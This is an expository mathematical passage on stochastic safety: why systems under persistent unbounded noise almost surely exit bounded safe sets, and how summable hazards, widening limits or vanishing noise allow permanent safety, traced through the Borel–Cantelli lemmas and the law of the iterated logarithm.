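# Why systems under persistent unbounded noise eventually fail, and when they can stay safe forever

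## What it means to stay safe forever under noise

A stochastic system is one whose state changes partly by rule and partly by chance. Engineers model cars, power grids and walking robots this way because a controller can correct for gusts, load changes and uneven ground but cannot foresee them. Such a system is usually considered safe if its state stays within set limits, as when a car stays between the road's edges or a power converter stays within its permitted voltage range. Often the system has no planned stopping date, so the natural requirement is that its state stay within the limits forever. Under the most common model of chance, no controller can meet that requirement. If random shocks with no largest possible size keep arriving at undiminished strength, and the limits enclose a bounded region that does not grow, the state eventually leaves that region with probability one.

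### States, shocks and exits

Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and x(k) is the state at step k. A rule turns x(k) into the next state, and a random disturbance w(k), the noise, shifts the result. Noise is bounded if there is a limit on how large a shock can be. For instance, rounding to the nearest whole number never moves a value by more than one half. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, is unbounded because there is always a nonzero probability of a shock larger than any given size. A shock of more than five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million draws, and one of more than ten about once in 7 × 10²².

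The safe set is the collection of states that count as safe, and it is bounded if it fits inside some finite ball. The exit time, written τ, is the first step at which the state is outside the safe set; it is infinite if that never happens. The survival probability at step N is P(τ > N), the probability that the exit comes later than N. It can only fall or stay level as N grows, and its limit is the probability of staying safe forever. The hazard rate h(k) is the probability of leaving at the step after k, given that the state has not left so far. To last N steps a system has to get through each of them in turn, so the survival probability is a product:

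P(τ > N) = (1 − h(0)) × (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(N − 1)).

*A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies these definitions outside control engineering, to AI agents that work through long series of tasks with software tools. For these agents, the exit is the first breach of a safety constraint that still applies, and the hazard at each opportunity depends on the agent's whole history up to that point.

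An event happens almost surely if its probability is one. Someone who tosses a fair coin forever will almost surely see heads at some point, because an endless run of tails is logically possible but has probability zero. A requirement has an infinite horizon if it covers all future time.

One small system can carry all of this. Let the state be a single number that follows

x(k+1) = 0.5 x(k) + w(k),

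where w(k) is standard Gaussian noise (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and let the safe set be the interval from −5 to 5. The halving plays the part of the controller, since it pulls the state back towards 0 at every step.

The probability of an exit at the next step depends on the current state. From 0, an exit requires a shock larger than 5 in either direction, which has a probability of about 5.7 in ten million. From 4, the state halves to 2, so a shock above 3 is enough, and that happens about 0.13% of the time. From the edge, the state halves to 2.5, and the probability of an exit is about 0.6%, almost eleven thousand times the probability from 0.

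A better controller would lower these numbers, but only to a point. Even if it reset the state to 0 before every shock, the hazard would still be 5.7 in ten million at each step. No controller could do better, because it must act before the shock, and 0 is the safest state to be in when the shock arrives. Since the hazard never falls below this level, the survival probability of this system tends to zero as the number of steps grows.

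### Four claims that sound alike

"The system is safe with high probability" can mean several things. The table lists four claims from the literature and shows whether each holds in the running example when the state starts at 0.

| Claim | Formal statement | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Stagewise safety | At each step k taken alone, P(x(k) is safe) ≥ 1 − ε | True with ε = 0.000015 |
| Finite-horizon safety | P(τ > N) ≥ 1 − ε | True for N = 1,000 with ε = 0.015 |
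| Possible permanent safety | P(τ = ∞) > 0 | False |
| Certain permanent safety | P(τ = ∞) = 1 | False |

Stagewise safety, the weakest kind, limits the probability of being outside the safe set at each step separately. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) distinguishes such constraints from joint constraints, which apply to the entire path. The difference matters because different trajectories can fail at different steps. In the running example, at most 15 in a million trajectories are outside the safe set at any step, but up to 1.5% may fail at some point in a thousand steps. This upper limit comes from adding the per-step probabilities (Boole's inequality). After about 67,000 steps it exceeds 100% and gives no information.

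Most engineers settle for safety over a finite horizon, which needs less margin than one might expect. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2024), in *Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems*, point out that no bounded set can meet a worst-case standard, under which every possible shock must leave the system safe, when the noise is unbounded. They instead ask for a small probability of failure up to a final time T, and their bound depends on T only through its logarithm. By their bound, 99% safety in the running example is guaranteed by limits at ±5.7 over 1,000 steps and by limits at ±7.1 over a million steps. Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, similarly design controllers that limit the probability of exit within K steps. But no fixed limits are wide enough for every T at once.

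*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) considers systems whose noise has a bounded range and the same distribution at every step. It proves that some starting state has a positive probability of staying safe forever exactly when the safe set contains a robust invariant set, meaning a region that no shock in the range can push the state out of. So if permanent safety has a positive probability from one starting state, it is certain from some starting state, though not necessarily the same one.

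If the Gaussian noise in the running example is cut off so that no shock exceeds 2.5, the state can reach at most 2.5 + 2.5 = 5 from the edge. The whole safe set is then invariant, and safety is permanent from every start. If the noise is cut off at 3 instead, three shocks in a row near the maximum carry the state from 0 to about 3, then 4.5, then 5.25, which is outside the safe set. An invariant region would have to extend to ±6, which does not fit inside the safe set, so by the equivalence the probability of permanent safety is zero from every start. Real disturbances always have some physical limit, but the limit makes permanent safety possible only if it is small compared with how strongly the controller pulls the state back.

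The four claims are easy to confuse. In *Piecewise Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) look for the controller that maximises the probability of staying in a bounded safe set under Gaussian noise, over a horizon that may be infinite. Over an infinite horizon that probability is zero for every controller, so every controller maximises it. A 2021 paper presented a theorem guaranteeing that noisy systems stay safe forever with probability one, but So, Clark and Fan (2023) showed in *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* that the guarantee is invalid.

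Specialists mostly treat the negative result as too obvious to prove. Laurenti and Lahijanian (2023) remark in *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* that, over an infinite horizon, either there is a part of the safe set that the system never leaves, or the probability of safety is 0, as with additive Gaussian noise. Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti (2022), in *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions*, call the probability of eventually entering an unsafe region "trivially 1" when the noise is unbounded. Fochesato, Wang and colleagues (2025) say much the same in two sentences of *Synthesis of safety certificates for discrete-time uncertain systems via convex optimization*. None of the three papers offers a proof. They are right for a bounded safe set and additive Gaussian noise, but the claim that unbounded noise always makes failure certain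 is too strong.

### Certain failure has no date

Knowing that a system will almost surely fail is not enough to determine when it will fail. In the running example, the hazard at any step is between 5.7 in ten million and 0.62%, so the average exit time is between 161 and 1.74 million steps. The upper figure is also the best average that any controller could achieve against this noise. It equals 29 minutes if a step lasts a millisecond and nearly 4,800 years if a step lasts a day.

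In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) use a rimless wheel as their simplest model of walking. The wheel has eight spokes around a point mass and rolls down a slope, with each spoke's landing counted as a footstep. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, it rolls forever. When the slope varies at random from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel is certain to stop eventually, after about 643,600 steps on average. Byl and Tedrake consider "stable" the wrong word for such a machine and "unstable" misleading, so they borrow the physics term "metastable" for behaviour that lasts very long but ends with probability one.

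Physical limits on noise don't necessarily prevent eventual failure. In their simulation, Byl and Tedrake kept the random slopes within 10 degrees of the average, so the noise was bounded. The wheel is still certain to fail, as is the running example with its noise cut off at 3.

### Three ways out

The negative result assumes that the hazard never dies away, but this assumption can fail in three ways even if the noise stays unbounded.

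A system can have a positive probability of staying safe forever if its noise vanishes somewhere inside the safe set. For example, a state might start at 1, remain safe up to 5, and be multiplied at each step by exp(w(k) − ½), with w(k) standard Gaussian as before. The multiplier has no upper limit, and the first step has about a 1.7% chance of taking the state above 5. But the shocks scale with the state, so they shrink as it drifts towards 0, and a typical step multiplies it by about 0.6. Because the multiplier averages exactly 1, an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939 limits the probability of ever exceeding 5 to 20%. The probability of permanent safety is therefore between 80% and 98.3%. Laurenti and Lahijanian's remark does not cover this case because they assume that transition probabilities vary continuously with the state, and this assumption fails when noise vanishes at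 a single point.

The safe set can also be unbounded, or grow over time. A state that starts at 0, gains 1 per step on average under the same Gaussian noise, and is safe anywhere above −5 has a better than 99.99% chance of never falling that low. It moves away from the limit faster than the shocks are likely to bring it back. Limits that widen with time can have a similar effect even on a state with no average drift. The widening can be slow, since an extra 1.4 on each side was enough to lengthen the running example's horizon a thousandfold.

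Finally, the hazard can decline with time, for instance because the noise fades. Cordiano and colleagues use additive noise with shrinking variance, and noise that scales with the state, to show that safety over an infinite horizon does not require bounded noise. The hazard must fall fast enough that the hazard rates of all future steps add up to a finite total, so falling towards zero is not sufficient by itself.

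## The Borel–Cantelli lemmas and the sum of hazard rates (1909–1937)

Whether a system can stay safe forever depends on the sum of its hazard rates over all future steps. If the sum is infinite, an exit is certain. If the sum is finite and no single hazard equals one, the system has some chance of staying safe forever. Émile Borel found this rule for independent events in 1909, Francesco Paolo Cantelli removed the assumption of independence from one half of it in 1917, and Paul Lévy's 1937 version does not require independence at all. In the most common case in control engineering, the hazard never falls below some fixed positive level, and a very short proof shows that an exit is certain without using these results.

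### A hazard that never falls below a fixed level

Suppose that from every safe state the probability of leaving at the next step is at least ε, where ε is a positive number that does not depend on the state. The hazard rate h(k) is the average of these probabilities over the trajectories that are still safe at step k, and an average of numbers that are all at least ε is itself at least ε. Every step therefore multiplies the survival probability by 1 − ε or less, so

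P(τ > n) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ,

and the right-hand side tends to zero.

*Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (Culbertson, Cosner and colleagues, 2023) finds such an ε for systems whose next state is f(x(k)) + d(k), where f is a fixed rule and d(k) is a Gaussian shock. The paper takes a ball of radius B as the safe set and assumes that f alone never moves a state out of it. Since f(x(k)) is then at most B from the centre, any shock longer than 2B pushes the next state out of the ball. Gaussian noise has no largest value, so such a shock has a positive probability ε. Staying inside for K steps requires K independent shocks of length 2B or less, so its probability is at most (1 − ε)ᴷ.

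A controller does not prevent eventual failure if its actions have a bounded range and the system responds continuously to them. Starting anywhere in a bounded safe set, the next state then lies within some distance R of the centre before the shock is added. A shock longer than R + B takes the state outside the set whatever action the controller chose, and the probability of such a shock serves as ε. The bound is the same even if the controller plans ahead, remembers the whole past or learns as it goes.

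Unlimited actions don't help either if all they can do is shift the noise. An action can slide the bell curve anywhere, but a window of finite width never covers all of a distribution that has no largest value. Cosner, Culbertson and Ames (2024), in *Bounding Stochastic Safety*, give about the simplest possible example:

x(k+1) = u(k) + d(k),

where the action u(k) can be any real number, d(k) is standard Gaussian, and the state is safe between −1 and 1. The best action is always 0, which centres the bell curve on the window. Even so, about 32% of shocks miss it at every step. Only 2.2% of runs survive ten steps, and about 3 in 10¹⁷ survive a hundred. Aiming at 0.5 instead raises the failure rate to 37.5% per step and cuts ten-step survival to 0.9%.

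Any positive ε is enough to prove that the probability of survival tends to zero, but an ε far below the true minimum hazard gives no useful time scale. In the running example B is 5, so the recipe of Culbertson and colleagues sets ε to the probability of a shock above 10, about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. But halving brings every safe state within 2.5 of 0, so a shock above 7.5 is enough to cause failure, which raises ε to 6.4 × 10⁻¹⁴. The true minimum hazard, from the state 0, is 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, so no controller can keep half of all trajectories safe for more than about 1.2 million steps.

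In 1939 Borel classed a probability of one in a million as negligible on the human scale, as Shafer and Vovk (2006) recount in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe*. The running example's minimum hazard per step is smaller than that, but it still makes failure certain over infinitely many steps.

### Borel's product

If the hazard has no positive minimum, what counts is how fast it falls. Continued without end, the earlier product for the survival probability gives the probability of staying safe forever:

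P(τ = ∞) = (1 − h(0)) × (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × …

This product is positive exactly when the hazards are summable, meaning that their infinite sum is finite, and none of them equals one. Since 1 − h is never greater than e⁻ʰ, the product of the first N factors is at most e raised to minus the sum of the first N hazards, so it goes to zero if that sum grows without limit. If the hazards are summable, those from some step M onwards total less than ½. A product of factors 1 − h is never less than one minus the sum of the h's, so the factors from M onwards multiply to more than ½. The finitely many factors before M are all positive if no hazard equals one, so the whole product is positive.

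The formula does not assume that steps are independent, because the hazards already contain whatever influence the past has.

Two hazard sequences, both starting at k = 2, show the difference between a finite and an infinite sum of hazards. If h(k) = 1/k², each factor 1 − h(k) equals (k − 1)(k + 1)/k², neighbouring factors partly cancel, and the product up to n is (n + 1)/(2n). The survival probability is 55% at n = 10 and 50.05% at n = 1,000, and it never drops below ½. If h(k) = 1/k, each factor is (k − 1)/k and the product up to n is 1/n. The survival probability is then 10% at n = 10, 0.1% at n = 1,000, and zero in the limit. Both hazards tend to zero, but the hazards 1/k² add up to about 0.645, while the sum of the hazards 1/k grows like the logarithm of n.

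With hazards 1/k, failure is certain and half of all trajectories fail at the first risky step, yet the average exit time is infinite. This average equals the sum of the survival probabilities over all steps, here 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + ⋯, which diverges. In the running example, the average is finite.

The product goes back to Borel's 1909 paper on what he called denumerable probability. Barone and Novikoff (1978) reconstruct his reasoning in *A History of the Axiomatic Formulation of Probability from Borel to Kolmogorov*. Borel imagined an infinite series of independent trials in which trial n succeeds with probability pₙ < 1. He calculated the probability of no success, of exactly one, of exactly two, and so on, and then of infinitely many. If "success" means a safety violation, his probability of no success is the product formula with pₙ in place of the hazard.

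For the other counts he used the odds uₙ = pₙ/(1 − pₙ). Changing a run without violations into one with a violation only at trial n replaces the factor 1 − pₙ with pₙ, which multiplies the probability by uₙ. The probability of exactly one violation is therefore the probability of none times the sum of all the uₙ. For exactly two violations, the sum is over the products uₘuₙ for all pairs m < n. Adding the probabilities for every finite count, including zero, gives the probability of none times (1 + u₁)(1 + u₂)(1 + u₃)…. Since 1 + uₙ = 1/(1 − pₙ), this total is exactly one when the pₙ are summable, so the probability of infinitely many violations is zero.

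If violations are independent and occur with probability 1/k² at each step k from 2 on, Borel's formulas give a 50% chance of no violation, 37.5% of exactly one, 10.7% of exactly two and 1.8% of more than two. The system of Cosner and colleagues would behave this way if its limits widened so that step k had violation probability 1/k², because its next state does not depend on its present one. Summable violation probabilities guarantee that violations eventually stop, but half of the trajectories in this example have at least one.

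If the pₙ have an infinite sum, each finite number of violations has probability zero, so infinitely many violations occur with probability one. Borel reached this conclusion but did not trust the argument, because it adds up infinitely many zeros. He replaced part of it with one that relied on an estimate, but Barone and Novikoff show that this estimate can grow without limit where the proof requires it to shrink. They also report Mark Kac's quip that nearly all the proofs in Borel's paper are false, although its theorems are all true.

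Borel's worry was about countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up just as those of finitely many do. The product formula depends on this rule because it equates the probability of staying safe forever with the limit of the survival probabilities. Cantelli assumed the rule, which he thought was free of theoretical objections. Bruno de Finetti and Maurice Fréchet argued about it in 1930, and Andrei Kolmogorov made it part of his axioms in 1933.

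The dispute over countable additivity matters only for the claim that permanent safety can have positive probability. Without countable additivity, the probability of staying safe forever could be smaller than the limit of the probabilities of staying safe for n steps. The claim that permanent safety has probability zero holds either way, because a trajectory that stays safe forever also stays safe for n steps, so the probability of permanent safety is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ for every n.

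### Cantelli's half: a finite sum

Borel's calculation assumes independence throughout. Cantelli, who was working as an actuary, needed no such assumption when the sum is finite, and the resulting statement is now the first Borel–Cantelli lemma:

*If A₁, A₂, … are any events whose probabilities have a finite sum, then with probability one only finitely many of them occur.*

The proof uses Boole's inequality. If infinitely many of the events occur, then for every N at least one of them occurs at N or later. The probability of that is at most P(A_N) + P(A_{N+1}) + …, which shrinks to zero as N grows because the full sum is finite.

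Regazzini (2005), in *Probability and statistics in Italy during the First World War*, credits this half to Cantelli. Barone and Novikoff find that Borel had already reasoned the same way in 1903, but about lengths on a line, and they argue that his attachment to independence kept him from applying this reasoning to probability.

For a system with safety limits, let A_k be the event that the state is outside the safe set at step k. If the probabilities of these violations have a finite sum, the first Borel–Cantelli lemma implies that, with probability one, only finitely many violations occur and the system eventually stays safe forever. The lemma gives no way to tell whether the last violation has already happened, and it doesn't guarantee a positive probability of avoiding violations altogether. Suppose that a system tosses a fair coin at each step until the first heads, leaves the safe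 set at that step, returns at the next and never leaves again. The violation probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on sum to one, but the system violates safety once with probability one. The hazard rate, which is the probability of a first violation at a given step if none has occurred before, is ½ at every step. The hazard rates therefore have an infinite sum, which implies that the probability of staying safe throughout is zero.

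If the violation probabilities add up to less than one, Boole's inequality gives a stronger result than the lemma, because the probability of no violation is at least one minus their sum. Cantelli used this in 1917 for what amounts to a safety problem. According to Regazzini, Cantelli sought the probability that an insurance company never loses more than its initial capital during its first n years. He assumed the accumulated gain after r years was Gaussian and obtained a lower bound on that probability from the chance of ruin in each year separately.

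His method still works with no final year if the company is profitable enough. The problem for a company with an initial capital of 5 and yearly gains that average 1 with a standard deviation of 1 is the same as for the drifting state that is safe above −5. The probabilities of being below the limit add up to about 23 in a million over all years, so that state has a better than 99.99% chance of permanent safety.

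### Borel's half: an infinite sum

The second Borel–Cantelli lemma covers the case in which the sum is infinite:

*If A₁, A₂, … are independent events whose probabilities have an infinite sum, then with probability one infinitely many of them occur.*

To prove the second lemma, fix any N. Because the events are independent, the probability that none of A_N, …, A_M occurs is the product of the factors 1 − P(Aₙ), which is at most e raised to minus the sum of the P(Aₙ). As M grows, the sum goes to infinity, so the product goes to zero. For each N, then, at least one event occurs at N or later with probability one. Since there are only countably many values of N, with probability one this holds for all of them, which means that infinitely many events occur.

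Borel had used similar reasoning as early as 1897. According to Shafer and Vovk, he argued that a power series usually diverges on the boundary of its region of convergence, because a point there lies in infinitely many independent arcs whose lengths have an infinite sum.

The proof of the second Borel–Cantelli lemma uses independence to write the probability of a joint event as a product, and the lemma is false without independence. Suppose a single coin toss at the start decides whether a system fails immediately and stays outside its limits forever, or enters a safe set that it never leaves. The probability of being outside is ½ at every step, so the violation probabilities have an infinite sum, yet half of all trajectories are safe forever. The hazard rate is ½ at the first step and 0 afterwards, so the product formula correctly gives a probability of ½ of staying safe forever.

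The same thing can happen when the violation probability falls to zero. Suppose a system starts inside the safe set at step k = 2. At each step k, it leaves with probability 1/k² if it is inside and returns with probability 2/k if it is outside. An absence that begins around step k lasts about k steps on average, so the probability of being outside is close to 1/k for large k, and the sum of these probabilities is infinite. But the hazards, 1/k², have a finite sum, and half of all trajectories never leave.

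*On the Use of the Borel-Cantelli Lemma in Markov Chains* (Stepanov, 2013) proves a lemma for such cases. It assumes that the events' probabilities tend to zero and that the chance of the next event depends only on whether the current one occurred. Instead of the sum of P(Aₙ₊₁), the lemma uses the sum of the probabilities of Aₙ₊₁ given that Aₙ did not occur. With probability one, only finitely many events occur if this sum is finite, and infinitely many occur if it is infinite. For a system with safety limits, this amounts to counting departures and ignoring time spent outside. In the example the sum of 1/k² is finite, so with probability one a trajectory leaves only finitely many times.

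The independence assumption can also be weakened. Stepanov notes that Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi needed only pairwise independence, under which any two of the events are independent but larger groups need not be. He also cites a 2002 result of Valentin Petrov. Suppose that the sum is infinite and that, for all large i and j, two different events Aᵢ and Aⱼ occur together with a probability of at most C times P(Aᵢ)P(Aⱼ), where C is at least 1. Then infinitely many events occur with a probability of at least 1/C. For the system decided by a single coin toss, two violations occur together with probability ½, which is twice the product ½ × ½. So C is 2, and Petrov's bound is ½, which equals the true probability of infinitely many violations.

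In the running example, successive states are not independent, because half of each state carries over to the next. The second lemma still proves that an exit is certain when applied to the shocks. Shocks larger than 7.5 are independent events with the same positive probability at every step, so their probabilities have an infinite sum and infinitely many of them occur. The first such shock takes the state out of the safe set if it has not already left.

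### Lévy's conditional version

Finding independent events inside a dependent process takes some ingenuity, and often there are none to find. Lévy's lemma of 1937 avoids the search by replacing the probability of each event with its probability given everything that has happened so far:

*With probability one, infinitely many of the events A₁, A₂, … occur exactly when the sum of the conditional probabilities P(Aₙ given the past) is infinite.*

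The sum in this statement is random because it depends on the path the process takes. If the events are independent, the conditional probabilities equal the ordinary ones, and the second Borel–Cantelli lemma follows. The first lemma also follows, because the average of the random sum equals the sum of the ordinary probabilities. If this second sum is finite, the random sum is finite with probability one.

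A betting argument proves that if the conditional probabilities of the events have an infinite sum, then infinitely many of the events occur with probability one. A gambler starts with one unit of money at step N and at every step stakes all of it, at fair odds, on the next event not occurring. If the event has conditional probability p and does not occur, the gambler's money grows by a factor of 1/(1 − p). If it does occur, the gambler loses everything. Suppose that no event occurs from step N on although the conditional probabilities have an infinite sum. The product of the factors 1 − p is then zero, so the gambler's money grows beyond every limit. But the expected amount never changes because the odds are fair, so by Ville's inequality the probability that the money ever exceeds λ is at most 1/λ. The probability that it grows beyond every limit is therefore zero.

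The converse follows from counting events only while the accumulated conditional probabilities stay below some limit c. The expected count is at most c, so the count is finite with probability one. This holds for every whole number c, and any finite sum is below one of them, so with probability one a path with a finite sum has only finitely many events.

The lemma gives two results about safety, depending on what the past includes. If the past includes only the record of exits, then for a trajectory still safe at step k, the conditional probability of a first exit is the hazard rate h(k). An exit is then certain if the hazard rates have an infinite sum, which also follows from Borel's product. If the past also includes the states, the conditional probability is the risk of an exit from the trajectory's current state. A trajectory can then stay safe forever only if the risks along its path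 have a finite sum.

The second statement also applies to some systems with no minimum risk ε. Suppose that in the running example only states below −5 count as unsafe, so the safe set has no upper limit. The risk of an exit then gets arbitrarily close to zero as the state grows. From a state of 1,000, for example, the halving leads to 500, and only a shock below −505 could cause an exit. But the halving keeps bringing the state back to 0 or below, and each time the risk of an exit is at least 2.9 in ten million. These risks have an infinite sum, so the state eventually falls below −5 with probability one. The insurer with the same lower limit can avoid ruin forever because its capital tends to grow, and its yearly risk of ruin falls fast enough for the sum to be finite.

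## Safe boundaries that grow with time and the law of the iterated logarithm (from 1924)

The insurer in the last example can survive forever because its capital drifts away from a fixed limit. A system can also stay safe forever if its limits move away from the state fast enough. If nothing pulls the state back, the limits have to widen slightly faster than the square root of the number of steps. If a controller pulls the state back at a steady rate, as in the running example, the limits only have to grow like the square root of the logarithm of the number of steps, multiplied by a large enough constant.

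### Noise that accumulates

Without the halving, the running example becomes a random walk,

x(k+1) = x(k) + w(k),

so the state is the sum of all shocks so far. A robot that estimates its position by adding up noisy measurements of its own steps makes errors of this kind. After n steps the standard deviation is √n, so no fixed limits can hold the state. Limits at a constant multiple of √n fail too. The probability of being outside ±3√n, for instance, is 0.27% at every step, and at widely spaced times these are nearly independent chances, so the state goes outside infinitely often.

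The law of the iterated logarithm gives the rate that is just fast enough. With probability one,

lim sup x(n) / √(2n log log n) = 1,

where log is the natural logarithm. In other words, the state goes above 0.99 times √(2n log log n) infinitely often and above 1.01 times it only finitely often. By symmetry the same holds below zero. Aleksandr Khinchin proved the law for coin tossing in 1924. Kolmogorov extended it in 1929 to independent shocks of varying size, with the total variance so far in place of n. The textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Probability Theory* (2018) also credits Lévy for coin tossing and Cantelli for the general case. As Khoshnevisan and Levin (2005) recount in *A Coupling, and the Darling-Erdős Conjectures*, Philip Hartman and Aurel Wintner showed in 1941 that a finite variance is enough if all shocks have the same distribution.

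The shape of the noise doesn't matter here. A walk that moves one unit left or right with each coin toss has bounded shocks, yet it has the same envelope as the Gaussian walk and eventually leaves every bounded set.

The envelope is about 62 after a thousand steps, 2,300 after a million and 78,000 after a billion. Almost all of this growth comes from √n. Measured in standard deviations, the envelope rises only from 1.97 to 2.29 to 2.46.

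### Where the double logarithm comes from

Adding up the probabilities of being outside the boundary at each step does not prove the law. The probability that x(n) exceeds c√(2n log log n) is roughly (log n)^(−c²), and the sum of these over all n is infinite for every c. The method fails because the sum counts the same excursion many times; a walk that is far out at step 1,000,000 is still far out at step 1,000,001.

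The standard remedy is to cut time into geometrically growing blocks, with block n running from step αⁿ to step αⁿ⁺¹ for some α above 1. *A remark on elephant random walks* (Shibata and Shirai, 2025) gives a short proof of this kind. Since log log αⁿ is log n plus a constant, the probability that the walk exceeds the limit anywhere in block n is roughly n^(−c²). If c is above 1, these probabilities have a finite sum, so by the first Borel–Cantelli lemma the walk exceeds the limit in only finitely many blocks. Choosing α close to 1 keeps the limit almost constant within each block, so the blocks weaken the bound very little.

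For the other half of the law, α has to be large, so that the walk's change during a block makes up nearly all of its position at the end of the block. The changes in different blocks are independent, and the probability that the change in block k exceeds the envelope is of order 1/(k√log k). These probabilities have an infinite sum, so by the second lemma the change exceeds the envelope in infinitely many blocks. Shibata and Shirai cover a wider class of Gaussian processes, in which the changes are correlated. They use Erdős and Rényi's version of the lemma, which only requires the correlations to be small on average.

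By step n, a random walk has had about log n nearly independent chances (up to a constant factor), one per block, to be unusually far from its start. The largest of m independent Gaussian values is about √(2 log m) standard deviations, so setting m = log n gives the factor √(2 log log n) in the formula.

### The test for borderline limits

The law does not settle what happens when the limits grow at the same rate as the envelope to leading order. An integral test does. It goes by the names of Kolmogorov, Ivan Petrowsky, Erdős and William Feller. *A game-theoretic proof of Erdos-Feller-Kolmogorov-Petrowsky law of the iterated logarithm* (2014) proves it for coin tossing with a betting argument, much like the one behind Lévy's lemma. Khoshnevisan and Levin give it as a sum, following Erdős (1942) and Feller (1946). Let the limit at step n be r(n)√n, where r never decreases. With probability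 one, the walk exceeds the limit only finitely often if

Σ (r(n)/n) e^(−r(n)²/2)

is finite, and infinitely often if it is infinite.

The term in the sum is the product of two factors. The first is the probability of being more than r standard deviations out, which is proportional to e^(−r²/2)/r. The second is the number of new chances to cross the limit that each step adds, which is about r²/n because a walk that far out takes about n/r² steps to change its position noticeably relative to the limit.

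One can now try limits slightly wider than the envelope:

r(n)² = 2 (log log n + c log log log n).

The sum is finite only if c is above 3/2, a threshold Balsubramani (2026) also derives in *The multiply iterated law of the iterated logarithm*. With c = 0, the limits are the envelope itself, and the walk exceeds them infinitely often. The correction becomes negligible as the number of steps goes to infinity, but at a billion steps, c = 3/2 widens the limits from 2.46 to 3.06 standard deviations, so the leading term alone is a poor approximation at any horizon an engineer would care about.

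### Systems that a controller pulls back

In the running example, the correlation between two states halves with every step between them, so nearly every step is a new chance for the state to be far from its mean. After k steps there have been about k chances instead of log k, and the envelope is √(2 log k) standard deviations. The standard deviation no longer keeps growing but settles at √(4/3) ≈ 1.155, where halving the state removes as much variance at each step as the new shock adds.

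The constant comes from the Gaussian tail. A Gaussian variable is more than x standard deviations from its mean with probability of about (0.8/x) e^(−x²/2). For limits at c√(log k) standard deviations, the probability of being outside at step k is therefore about

(0.8 / (c√log k)) × k^(−c²/2).

The sum over all steps is finite exactly when c²/2 > 1, which means c > √2. At c = √2 the terms are of order 1/(k√log k), as in the block argument, and their sum is infinite.

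*Bounding Ornstein-Uhlenbeck Processes and Alikes* (Xie, 2014) proves the continuous-time version, starting from the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which a pull proportional to the distance from a resting point acts against continuous Gaussian noise. This process is Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time, with its values rescaled and its time changed. When the process has run for a time t, the Brownian motion has run for a time proportional to e^(λt), where λ measures the strength of the pull. Inserting that time into the law of the iterated logarithm turns log log into a single logarithm.

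Xie's theorem applies to systems of any dimension, including those with an additional nonlinear force, so long as the force grows more slowly than the distance from the origin. With probability one,

lim sup ‖X(t)‖ / √(log t) = √(2λ₁),

where λ₁ is the long-run variance, without the nonlinear force, in the direction in which the state spreads most. Neither the starting state nor the nonlinear force affects the limit. A better controller can reduce λ₁, but the state still grows like √(log t).

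In the running example the envelope is 1.155 × √(2 log k). It is about 4.3 after a thousand steps, 6.1 after a million and 7.4 after a billion. It passes the fixed limit of 5 around step 12,000. With the perfect controller, which resets the state to 0 before every shock, the standard deviation is 1 and the envelope reaches 5 around step 270,000.

The state sometimes leaves the envelope. Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000,000 it spends about two steps outside on average, and the expected number grows without bound, though very slowly. A typical run's largest excursion is somewhat smaller than the envelope. In half of all runs the state stays within ±3.9 for a thousand steps and within ±5.7 for a million.

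In a stabilised system, unlike a random walk, how fast the limits must grow depends on the shape of the noise distribution. If the probability of a large shock falls exponentially with its size, as with Laplace noise, the limits have to grow like log k instead of √(log k). If the shocks are bounded, wide enough limits can stay fixed.

### Inside eventually and inside always

By the first Borel–Cantelli lemma, a finite sum of violation probabilities only guarantees that violations eventually stop. The probability that none ever happens depends on how large the sum is.

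Suppose the limits in the running example stay at ±5 until c × 1.155 × √(log k) exceeds 5, and follow that formula from then on. The table compares four values of c for a state that starts at 0. The last column treats violations at different steps as independent, which is nearly true here.

| c | Limits at a million steps | Limits at a billion steps | Inside from some time on? | Probability of never leaving |
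|---|---|---|---|---|
| √2 ≈ 1.414 | ±6.07 | ±7.43 | No | 0 |
| 1.42 | ±6.09 | ±7.46 | Yes, almost surely | about 0.05% |
| 1.5 | ±6.44 | ±7.88 | Yes, almost surely | about 64% |
| 2 | ±8.58 | ±10.51 | Yes, almost surely | about 99.7% |

Mathematically, the important change is from √2 to 1.42. At √2 violations never stop, while at 1.42 a run has about eight on average and then no more. But at a billion steps the two sets of limits differ by only 0.03, and in either case the state almost certainly leaves them at some point. An engineer would care far more about the change from 1.42 to 1.5, which raises the probability of permanent safety from 1 in 2,000 to nearly two in three.

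With c = √2 the survival probability also falls so slowly that about one run in six is still inside after a billion steps, although the probability of staying inside forever is zero. We could not use a simulation of realistic length to tell this case apart from one in which permanent safety is possible.

With Gaussian noise, if the state almost surely stays inside the boundary from some step on, then it has a positive probability of never leaving at all. If the state is likely to stay inside from step N on, then some states at step N have a positive probability of staying inside from then on, and the system can reach those states without having left earlier. This is not true for every kind of noise, since the coin-tossing system of the previous section always leaves exactly once.

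When the limits widen over time and the noise is Gaussian, permanent safety can also be possible without being certain from any starting state. For example, its probability can be 64% from the middle of the safe set. With a fixed safe set and bounded noise, the equivalence that Wu and colleagues proved means that permanent safety is either certain from some starting state or impossible from all of them.

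Random walks can have permanent limits too, and Ville's inequality gives an explicit example. For any number η, a gambler can bet on the walk at fair odds so that the stake of one unit has become exp(ηx(n) − η²n/2) after n steps. Splitting the initial stake over all values of η in the proportions of a standard bell curve gives a total fortune of

exp(x(n)²/(2(n+1))) / √(n+1).

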